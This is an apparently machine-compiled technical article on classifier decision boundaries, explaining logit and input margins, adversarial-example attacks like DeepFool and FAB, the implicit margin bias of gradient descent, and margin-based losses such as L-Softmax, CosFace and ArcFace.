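# Margin penalties and mixup training: moving a classifier's decision boundary away from its training samples

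## Decision boundaries, margins and the cross-entropy loss

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from training samples, which are inputs already labelled with their class. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a large enough network usually learns to classify nearly every training sample correctly. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where its answer changes from one class to another. This boundary can separate the training samples perfectly and still pass very close to many of them. Margin penalties and mixup are two proposed changes to the training procedure that aim to move the boundary further from the samples.

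### Scores, labels and the loss

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat yields logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

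The label takes the same form as the prediction, a list of probabilities. A one-hot label puts everything on the true class, so a cat is (1, 0, 0). A soft label spreads the probability over several classes, for example (0.7, 0.3, 0). Cross-entropy then measures how badly a prediction $p$ fits a label $y$:

$$\text{CE} = -\sum_i y_i \ln p_i$$

With a one-hot label, the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true class. For the cat photograph, the loss is $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. If a photograph of a fox had produced the same logits, the loss would have been 2.41.

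Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to make the average cross-entropy over the original samples as small as possible. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that this average is zero exactly when every prediction equals its label. With one-hot labels, finite logits can't reach zero loss, because softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 1. So the loss can keep falling long after every sample is in the right class, and one way to lower it is to make the logits bigger. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 cuts the loss on the cat photograph from 0.41 to 0.14, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to about 0.00005. If the logits are multiplied by the same factor at every input, the predicted classes and the decision boundary don't change.

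With soft labels, scaling up the logits of a correct prediction can increase the loss. Against the label (0.7, 0.3, 0), the original logits give a loss of 0.708, and doubling them raises it to 0.743. The loss approaches its lower bound of 0.611 as the prediction approaches the label, where the gap between the cat and dog logits is about 0.85. Widening the gap beyond that increases the loss.

### The boundary and two kinds of margin

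Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For the classes cat, dog and fox, an input with logits (2, 2, 0) is on the boundary, but one with logits (2, 1, 1) is not, because dog and fox tie below cat and a small change to either logit would not change the prediction.

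How far is a sample from this boundary? One measure uses the network's output. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, which makes it 1 for the cat photograph. It is zero on the boundary and negative when the network gets the sample wrong. The other measure uses the input. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the sample that brings it to the boundary:

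$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ lies on the boundary}$$

A classifier's score for a point can change while the point's distance from the decision boundary stays the same. A linear classifier with two classes computes a single score $w^\top x + b$ and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Let $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. The point $(3, 4)$ then scores $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$. Its straight-line distance from the boundary is the score divided by the length of $w$, or $20/5 = 4$. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ raises the score to 40 and the length of $w$ to 10, so the distance is still 4. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, use this doubling to show that the raw score is a poor measure of confidence, because anyone can make it as large as they like "without really changing anything meaningful".

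In a deep network, the slope of the scores varies from place to place, so two samples with the same logit margin can be at different distances from the boundary. With a logit margin of 10, the boundary is about 0.1 away if the margin falls by 100 per unit of distance, but about 10 away if it falls by 1 per unit. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the logit margin and the input margin are "very different" despite their similar names. A single pass through the network gives the logit margin exactly, but computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable.

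### Measuring a change to an image

An input margin means little unless we know how it was measured. A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, and a change to the image is another list of the same length. Three norms, or ways of reducing that second list to a single size, are common in this field. The $l_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The $l_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change.

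Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1 here. Changing one of them by 0.1 has size 0.1 under all three norms. Changing every one of them by 1/255, a single step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, has size 0.004 under $l_\infty$, 0.22 under $l_2$ and 12 under $l_1$. Distances to a boundary also depend on the norm. The point in the linear example is 4 away under $l_2$, 5 away under $l_1$ and 2.9 away under $l_\infty$, where moving both coordinates by the same amount has the same size as moving one.

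This matters a great deal for images because they have so many coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) work through the linear case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a classifier has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and every input number moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction set by the sign of its weight, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$. The $l_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$ however large $n$ becomes. With 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and steps of 1/255, the score moves by 1.2. If that score is the difference between the cat and dog logits, the shift overturns the logit margin of 1 in the cat example, and no viewer would notice the change. Steps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, shifting the score by about 0.02. A boundary can therefore be very near in a few directions and far away in most others. Mickisch and colleagues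 draw the same conclusion from earlier experiments with random noise.

### A boundary midway between two clusters

Suppose red dots fill a circle of radius 1 cm on the left of a sheet of paper and blue dots fill a circle of the same size on the right, with their centres 10 cm apart. Any vertical line in the 8 cm gap between the circles separates the colours. One such line lies 0.1 cm from the edge of the red circle, and another lies in the middle, 4 cm from each circle. The first line would misclassify a new red dot 0.2 cm outside its circle, towards the blue side, but the middle line would classify it correctly.

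A classifier can have almost zero cross-entropy loss on the training dots whether its line runs beside the red dots or through the middle. Suppose the score difference across the line beside the red dots changes by 100 per centimetre. The nearest red dot then has a logit margin of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005, and every other dot has a smaller loss. With the same slope, the middle line would have an even lower loss, but both losses are close to zero. Elsayed and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which they trained a four-layer network for 10,000 steps with cross-entropy and again with a loss that favours distance from the boundary. Both versions classified 100% of the training points correctly, but their boundaries were visibly different. On real images, the position of the boundary under cross-entropy has to be measured, and Mickisch and colleagues found that it moved closer to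 the samples as training went on.

The support vector machine (SVM) is the classical method for finding the middle line. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, start from the observation that not every surface that separates the training data will do well on new data, and choose the one with the largest margin. The linear version takes a few steps. Label the classes $+1$ and $-1$. Since rescaling $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary where it is, fix the scale so that the nearest sample scores exactly 1 in the correct direction. Its distance from the boundary is then $1/\|w\|$, and making that distance as large as possible means making $w$ as short as possible:

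$$\min_{w,b} \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every sample } i$$

The samples that score exactly 1 are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. In the picture, these would be the innermost red and blue dots. The dots farther out could move anywhere behind them without shifting the line. Cortes and Vapnik also report that, when the boundary separates the training data without error, the expected probability of a mistake on a new sample is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training samples, whatever the number of input dimensions.

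When classes overlap, as real ones often do, no line satisfies every constraint. The usual remedy, the soft margin, lets a sample fall short of the required score but adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall. A constant sets how heavily these penalties weigh against a wide margin. Margin penalties for deep networks work in much the same way, but they cannot rely on $1/\|w\|$ for the distance, because that formula holds only when the boundary is flat.

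### Why move the boundary

One hope is better accuracy on new inputs. If samples of a class tend to fall near other samples of that class, a boundary with some clearance around the training samples should catch the newcomers as well. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, make this exact for two classes. Suppose every training sample is at least $\gamma$ from the boundary. Cut the input space into regions no more than $\gamma$ across, and let a cell be one region paired with one label. A new sample that shares a cell with a training sample then gets the same verdict, right or wrong. From this they derive a bound on the gap between the error rate on new samples and the error rate on the $n$ training samples. With $K$ cells, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap is no more than

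$$\sqrt{\frac{2K \ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

A larger margin allows larger cells, so fewer are needed and the bound is tighter. For images, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. Cutting each of 3,072 axes in half produces $2^{3072}$ cells, and the bound drops below 1 only when there are more training samples than cells. Real images fill a tiny part of that space, so a larger margin may still improve generalization, but this needs testing on held-out data. The usual test is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right.

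The other hoped-for benefit is robustness to adversarial perturbations, which the input margin measures by definition. If a correctly classified sample is $\gamma$ from the boundary, no perturbation smaller than $\gamma$, measured in the same norm, can change its predicted label. This guarantee covers only that sample, so a wide margin around the training samples protects test inputs only to the extent that they also lie far from the boundary.

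An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible but carefully chosen changes could alter a network's predictions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to people, only one of which the network names correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when a specified attack may alter them within a stated size limit. It can be much lower than accuracy on unaltered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits. When they let every pixel change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves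 the digits readable to people, it misclassified 99%.

Three attacks come up again and again:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method that produced that 99%, changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step, using the gradient of the loss to choose each direction.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many such steps and stays within the size limit throughout; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test.
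- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four different attacks that need no tuning by the user.

Any report of robust accuracy should name the attack used, because a weak attack overstates the classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for all but two it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. They propose it as the minimum test for any new defence. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench reports results under AutoAttack and covered more than 120 defended models by 2022.

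Plain training checks a network's behaviour only at the training samples, and in *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) made this weakness their main argument for a different approach. A margin penalty addresses the weakness by adding a term to the cross-entropy that is positive for any sample whose margin is below a chosen target and zero for the rest, so a correctly classified sample still contributes to the loss if it is too near the boundary. Mixup, their method, instead specifies labels for points between the samples. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the soft label (0.7, 0.3, 0), and an even blend gets equal shares of cat and dog, which trains the network to score the two classes equally at the halfway point. Mixup doesn't compute any distances, whereas a penalty on the input margin needs an estimate of each training sample's distance to the boundary.

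## Measuring how far the boundary lies from a sample

The fastest way to estimate a sample's distance to the boundary is a formula that treats the network as linear around the sample. The estimate can be much too large or much too small. Search methods take longer, but they end at an input that the network labels differently, so the distance they find is never too small.

### The linearised distance

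Suppose a network assigns a sample $x$ to class $i$, and let $j$ be any other class. A change $\delta$ brings the two classes to a tie when their logits satisfy $f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta)$. Elsayed and colleagues replace both logits with straight-line approximations at $x$. These use the gradient $\nabla f$, which lists how fast a logit changes with each input number. The tie then becomes one linear equation:

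$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) + \big(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\big)^\top \delta = 0$$

Many changes solve this equation, and we want the smallest. Write $a$ for the difference between the two gradients. Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can do:

$$|a^\top \delta| \le \|a\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

Closing the gap between the logits therefore takes a change of at least the gap divided by $\|a\|_q$. There is always a direction in which the two sides of the inequality are equal, so a change of exactly that size is enough. The result is the linearised distance:

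$$\tilde d(x) = \frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the distance. The $l_2$ norm is its own dual, and the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms are duals of each other. An $l_\infty$ distance therefore requires the $l_1$ norm of the gradient difference.

The linear classifier from the previous section, $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, shows why. It scores 20 at the point $(3, 4)$, which is 4 away from the boundary under $l_2$. Under $l_\infty$ both coordinates can move by the full amount $t$, which lowers the score by $7t$, so the distance is $20/7$, or about 2.86. Under $l_1$ the two movements are added together, so the shortest path to the boundary moves only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight, and the distance is $20/4 = 5$. All three values are exact because the classifier is linear.

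Unlike the logit margin, the linearised distance doesn't change if we multiply every logit by ten, because the gap and the gradients grow together.

With more than two classes, the distance to the boundary is the smallest distance to any rival class. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose a cat photograph has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and that the difference between the cat and dog gradients has norm 10, while the difference between the cat and fox gradients has norm 40. The estimated distance is then $1/10 = 0.1$ to dog and $2/40 = 0.05$ to fox. Each rival needs its own gradient, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes. Checking only the rivals with the highest logits takes less computation but can miss the nearest one.

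### How the estimate errs

The gradient at a sample gives the score's slope only at that point. For example, a network with a single input $x$ might have the score $g(x) = x^2 - 1$, with a sample at $x = 3$. The score there is 8 and the slope is 6, so the linearised distance is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The nearest boundary point is $x = 1$, which is 2 away. The estimate is too small because the slope decreases toward the boundary, so the score falls more slowly than the formula assumes.

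The error can be much larger in the other direction. The function $\tanh(x)$ is steep near zero and almost flat further out. At $x = 2$, its value is 0.964 and its slope is only 0.071, so the estimate is about 13.6. The boundary is at zero, so the true distance is again 2. If we replace the score with $\tanh(2x)$, the boundary stays at zero, but the curve is even flatter at the sample and the estimate rises to about 373.

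This example is relevant in practice because, in a two-class network, the difference between the softmax probabilities is the tanh of half the logit difference. If the logits differ by $2x$, the probabilities differ by exactly $\tanh(x)$. For the sample at $x = 2$, the formula gives the correct distance of 2 when applied to the logits, but 13.6 when applied to the probabilities. It should therefore be applied to the logits, although layers inside the network can still flatten out in the same way.

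Flattening the gradient around a sample can increase its estimated linearised distance to the boundary without moving the boundary, so training can lower a loss that rewards this distance without making the true distance any larger. A flat gradient can also cause the attacks that would normally expose the problem to fail, an effect called gradient masking.

### Searching for the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, it computes the linearised distance to every rival class and moves the point onto the nearest linearised boundary. It recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats until the predicted class changes. The size of the total change is the estimated distance. Using the dual norm adapts the method to other norms, including $l_\infty$.

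For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. On $x^2 - 1$, a search starting at 3 moves to 1.67, 1.13 and then 1.008, covering 1.99 of the distance of 2 to the boundary at 1. Because the steps can stop just short of the boundary, the algorithm then increases the total change by 2% to move the point across. On real networks, the algorithm usually needed fewer than three steps.

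DeepFool still gives the wrong distance in the tanh example. Its first step jumps from 2 to −11.6, where the class is different, so the search stops with a distance of at least 13.6. A simple fix is to repeatedly halve the line between the sample and the point the search found, always keeping the half where the label changes. This leads back to the boundary at zero.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which is designed to end up closer to the original sample. Like DeepFool, FAB projects onto a linearised boundary, but it keeps every pixel within its valid range and pulls each step towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back and continues searching, keeping the nearest crossing it has found. These extra steps make it slower than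 a DeepFool search that stops at the first crossing. In the paper's tests, FAB found smaller changes on average than the best competing attacks, even with limited computation. It works for $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$.

Both searches, like any other attack, give only an upper bound on the distance. If the network labels $x$ and $x + \delta$ differently, the straight line between them must cross the boundary, so the nearest boundary point is at most $\|\delta\|$ from $x$. It may be much nearer, in a direction the search did not cover. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks to get this upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that no input within some radius of $x$ gets a different label.

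A comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues indicates how loose the upper bound can be. They tested DeepFool against the one-step attack FGSM and the slow optimisation method from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the average size of the change as a fraction of the size of the image, with both sizes measured under $l_2$, and the computing time per image in brackets. For FGSM, the size is the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

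| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | Optimisation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | no result |

The distance to the boundary measured with FGSM is five times the distance measured with DeepFool for the CIFAR-10 network, and about 25 times on ImageNet. DeepFool and the optimisation method give nearly the same distance on CIFAR-10, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that either found the nearest point. DeepFool is a greedy algorithm, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

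A weak search can also produce a wrong comparison. When the same researchers trained the CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, measuring with FGSM exaggerated the effect on its robustness. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness during the first extra pass through the data, but FGSM did not.

A fair comparison of two classifiers uses the same search, norm, test images and rule on pixel values for both. The rule on pixel values matters because a search that ignores the valid range may return a boundary point that no image file could contain. Failed searches need reporting too, because they may well come from the samples furthest from the boundary, or those with the least informative gradients, and leaving them out changes the average.

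### What gradient descent does to a linear classifier

Whether a margin penalty is needed depends on where plain training puts the boundary. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear classifier with the score $w^\top x$ and no bias term, on two classes that a linear boundary can separate. They proved that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss turns $w$ towards the direction that a support vector machine would choose, even though the loss has no margin term.

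This happens because, for a correctly classified sample with a high score, the loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{score}}$, and so does the sample's influence on the weights. If two samples have scores of 5 and 10, the one with the lower score has about 148 times as much influence. As training continues, $w$ grows, and once the scores have doubled to 10 and 20, the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the samples nearest the boundary have any noticeable influence, and $w$ becomes a weighted sum of them, which is the form of the SVM solution.

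The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After $t$ steps the loss is proportional to $1/t$, but the shortfall in the margin shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Halving the shortfall that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, during which the loss falls a thousandfold. The result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, can lead to a different boundary.

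In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy can leave a linear classifier with a far smaller margin than an SVM would achieve. Their proof starts from the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, and the two results are consistent. They appear to conflict because they treat the bias differently.

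Without a bias, the boundary must pass through the origin, and "maximum margin" means the largest margin among such boundaries. The usual way to add a bias $b$ is to append a constant 1 to every input and let gradient descent learn its weight. Soudry and colleagues point out that training then converges to the separating boundary with the smallest $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas an SVM minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone.

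For example, suppose one class has a single point at $(11, 1)$ and the other has a single point at $(9, 1)$. The boundary farthest from both is the vertical line $x_1 = 10$, at distance 1 from each. Scaled to give the points scores of $+1$ and $-1$, it has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -10$, so $\|w\|^2 + b^2 = 101$. The slanted line with $w = (1, -5)$ and $b = -5$ gives the points the same scores, but has $\|w\|^2 + b^2 = 51$. Gradient descent turns towards the slanted line, although it passes within 0.196 of each point.

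The slanted line is possible because both points have the same second coordinate, which gives the training a second constant to use as a bias. Nar and colleagues generalise this. Suppose all samples share the coordinates $\Delta_k$ along some set of perpendicular directions, and let $\gamma$ be the SVM's margin and $B$ the bias that training arrives at. The margin is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

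With $\gamma = 1$, $B = -5$ and one shared coordinate of 1, this gives 0.196 again. They conclude that the margin is likely to get worse as the data occupy fewer dimensions, because more coordinates are then shared. But $B$ also depends on the data. If the shared coordinate is 10 instead of 1, $B$ shrinks to about −0.1 and the margin rises to 0.71. Subtracting the average of the two points from both restores the full margin of 1. So low-dimensional data can produce a poor margin but don't always, and the margin depends heavily on where the data lie relative to the origin.

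To apply this to deep networks, Nar and colleagues looked at the penultimate layer, whose outputs feed into a final linear classifier. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. Under gradient descent with momentum, the layer's outputs lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam, or with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of a network's internal values), 20 of the 84 dimensions still captured almost all the variation.

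Their remedy, differential training, computes the loss on differences between samples of opposite classes. In the example above, the difference is $(2, 0)$. The shared coordinate cancels, so $w$ points along the first axis, and one can then set the bias to place the boundary midway between the classes. They proved that this method recovers the SVM direction for linear classifiers.

The same loss didn't produce a large input margin in a deep network, because a wide gap in the penultimate layer can still correspond to a tiny change in the image. Nar and colleagues switched to a squared loss, which trains the scores of each pair to differ by exactly 1. On images of planes and horses, the network trained this way reached 94.65% test accuracy, against 93.65% for cross-entropy, and PGD needed much larger changes to fool it. But the comparison changed both the pairing of samples and the shape of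 the loss, so we can't tell from it how much of the cross-entropy network's poor margin came from the bias.

### What happens during the training of a deep network

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the distances during training by running DeepFool after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) on 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images, under both $l_2$ and $l_\infty$. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on FASHION-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

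Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then declined, steeply at first and more slowly later. It kept declining after the error rates were already low. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout. With a fully connected network on MNIST, the distance also declined after the first epoch, but by less. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

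Overfitting and limited network capacity both explain these results poorly. The distances shrank while test error was still falling, whereas overfitting should have made it rise. If the network were too small to combine accuracy with a wide margin, no training method could have helped. Mickisch and colleagues tested this by training the same architectures adversarially, replacing half the images in every batch with versions altered by PGD. The boundary then stayed at a fairly steady distance, and on MNIST the average $l_2$ distance was nearly twice as large as under plain training.

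DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so the measured decline may differ from the true one. The small distances late in training prove that the boundary is close by then, but after the first epoch it may already have been closer than the large distances DeepFool found. When DeepFool failed, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to the image and tried again, which may have lengthened some of the measured distances. They recommend checking the results with other attacks or formal proofs.

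The decline doesn't contradict the theorem of Soudry and colleagues either. An SVM maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest sample, while Mickisch and colleagues report an average over many samples, some of them misclassified. More importantly, the theorem is about linear classifiers. A deep network can also raise its logit margins by making its scores change more steeply between the samples, while the distances in the input stay small.

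### Which directions lead to the boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, found that the boundary is close to a sample only in the few directions that carry information about the class. They first built a dataset of 10,000 samples with 100 coordinates each. One coordinate determined the class and the other 99 were noise, and they applied a random rotation to hide which direction was informative. They then trained a network with ten hidden layers and measured distances to its boundary with a version of DeepFool that could search only in chosen directions.

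The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction. It was 12.4 when the search was restricted to the 99 noise dimensions, and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of those dimensions. In a random three-dimensional subspace of the whole input, it was 27.9, because such subspaces usually overlap a little with the informative direction. Searching random subspaces therefore hides how much closer the boundary is in some directions than in others.

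With real images, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split the images into frequency bands, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones, while on CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. To check that this came from the data and not the network design, they swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The pattern largely reversed on MNIST and ImageNet.

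They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a boundary far from the samples in those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower than that of a network trained on the original images. The network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered test images correctly. Its boundary was close to the samples in the high frequencies, so removing the fine detail pushed most images across it. Training that network on filtered images for a few more epochs moved the boundary away in those frequencies.

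Another synthetic dataset from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows that a deep network doesn't necessarily learn the boundary with the widest margin. Along one direction the two classes alternated every 10 units, so a boundary with several bends could stay 5 units from every sample. Along another direction a flat boundary could separate the classes, but it had to pass within about 1 unit of the samples. The network learned the flat boundary. It switched to the bent boundary only when the researchers shrank the gap along the second direction to a fraction of its size. The network classified the test samples perfectly in both cases, and different random starting weights gave the same result.

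Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurements, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point. They then repeated the search, each time in directions perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50 directions. The table shows the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, when images are moved a given $l_2$ distance along the first and tenth of these directions.

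| Size of change | Plain training, nearest | Plain training, tenth | Adversarial training, nearest | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

For the network with plain training, the typical distance is slightly more than 0.1, about half the size of the change made by moving every number in the image by one 8-bit step. The distances differ for other kinds of images. On MNIST, reducing a network with plain training to about 2% accuracy took a change of size 2, eight times the size needed on CIFAR-10.

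The tenth direction is almost as effective as the nearest at causing errors, since a change of 0.25 along it lowers accuracy to 10.5%. Moving in random directions within the 50-dimensional subspaces also reached the boundary quickly. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sharp spikes in the boundary. Still, 50 dimensions are a small share of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If the boundary were flat and 0.1 away at its nearest point, moving in a random direction through the whole input space would typically reach it only after about 5.5 units, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

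With plain training, the distances from the images to the decision boundary were nearly the same for a much larger network as for ResNet-50. Adversarial training changed these distances far more than architecture did, and it flattened the boundary near the images.

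## Choosing where to impose a margin: outputs, features or inputs

A margin penalty can act on a network's logits, on the features in its last hidden layer, or on the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Robustness depends on that distance, but the logit margin takes far less computation because every training step already produces the logits. However, training can increase a margin in the logits or the features without moving the boundary.

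### Penalties on the logit margin

The simplest output penalty is the hinge loss, which also appears in the soft-margin SVM. For a sample with true class $y$, logits $z$ and a target margin $\Delta$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \Delta - (z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j)\big)$$

The cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a logit margin of 1, so a target margin of 2 gives a penalty of 1. Raising the cat logit to 3 brings the penalty to zero.

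Cross-entropy is already a smoothed version of this loss, as Kobayashi, in *Large Margin In Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019), shows by rewriting it:

$$\text{CE} = \ln\big(1 + e^{\rho - \text{margin}}\big), \quad \rho = \ln \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}$$

Here $\rho$ acts as the target margin, but it depends on the other logits. It is close to 0 when one rival class scores far above the other rivals, and it reaches $\ln(K-1)$ (4.6 for 100 classes) when all $K-1$ rivals tie. For the cat photograph, $\rho$ is 0.31.

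Replacing cross-entropy with the hinge loss doesn't work well in deep networks. In Kobayashi's preliminary experiments, convolutional networks failed to train properly with the hinge loss because it gives a gradient only to the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Kobayashi kept cross-entropy and added a term that evens out the logits of the wrong classes, which raises $\rho$. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this lowered the test error of a 13-layer network from 28.62% to 27.27%.

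A more basic weakness of a penalty on the logit margin is that scaling up all the logits can reduce it without moving the decision boundary. Suppose every training sample has a logit margin of 0.1 and the target is 1. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 10 multiplies every logit by 10, so every margin becomes 1 and the penalty falls from 0.9 to 0. A larger logit margin is evidence of a more distant boundary only if the logits haven't become steeper by the same factor.

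### Margins between features

One remedy is to take the scale out of the logits. If we ignore the biases, the logit of class $j$ is the dot product of that class's weight vector $w_j$ and the feature vector $h$ from the last hidden layer:

$$z_j = \|w_j\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_j$$

Rescaling changes the lengths of the two vectors but not the angle $\theta_j$ between them, so several losses treat the true class's angle as larger than it is, or its cosine as smaller. L-Softmax (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2016, *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*) multiplies the angle by a whole number $m$. CosFace subtracts $m$ from the cosine, and *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds $m$ to the angle. CosFace and ArcFace also set both lengths to 1 and multiply every cosine by a fixed scale $s$.

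The table compares them on a feature vector that is 40° from its own class's weight vector and 60° from the nearest rival's. The scores leave out the vector lengths and the scale. The rival's score is 0.50.

| Loss | True class's logit in training | Value of m | Score at 40° | Angle needed to beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ | none | 0.77 | below 60° |
| L-Softmax | ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(mθ) | 2 | 0.17 | below 30° |
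| CosFace | s (cos θ − m) | 0.35 | 0.42 | below 31.8° |
| ArcFace | s cos(θ + m) | 0.5 (28.6°) | 0.36 | below 31.4° |

Plain softmax already puts this sample in the right class. With any of the other three losses, the rival class scores higher during training, so the loss keeps pulling the feature vector towards the correct class. At test time the network uses the ordinary cosines. The L-Softmax formula holds only up to an angle of $180°/m$, where the cosine would start to rise again, so Liu and colleagues replace it beyond that angle with a curve that keeps falling.

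The effect is to squeeze each class's features into a narrower cone. For two classes with weight vectors of equal length, L-Softmax requires $m\theta_1 < \theta_2$ for the first class and the reverse for the second. If the weight vectors are $\theta_{12}$ apart, this leaves an empty gap of

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}\,\theta_{12}$$

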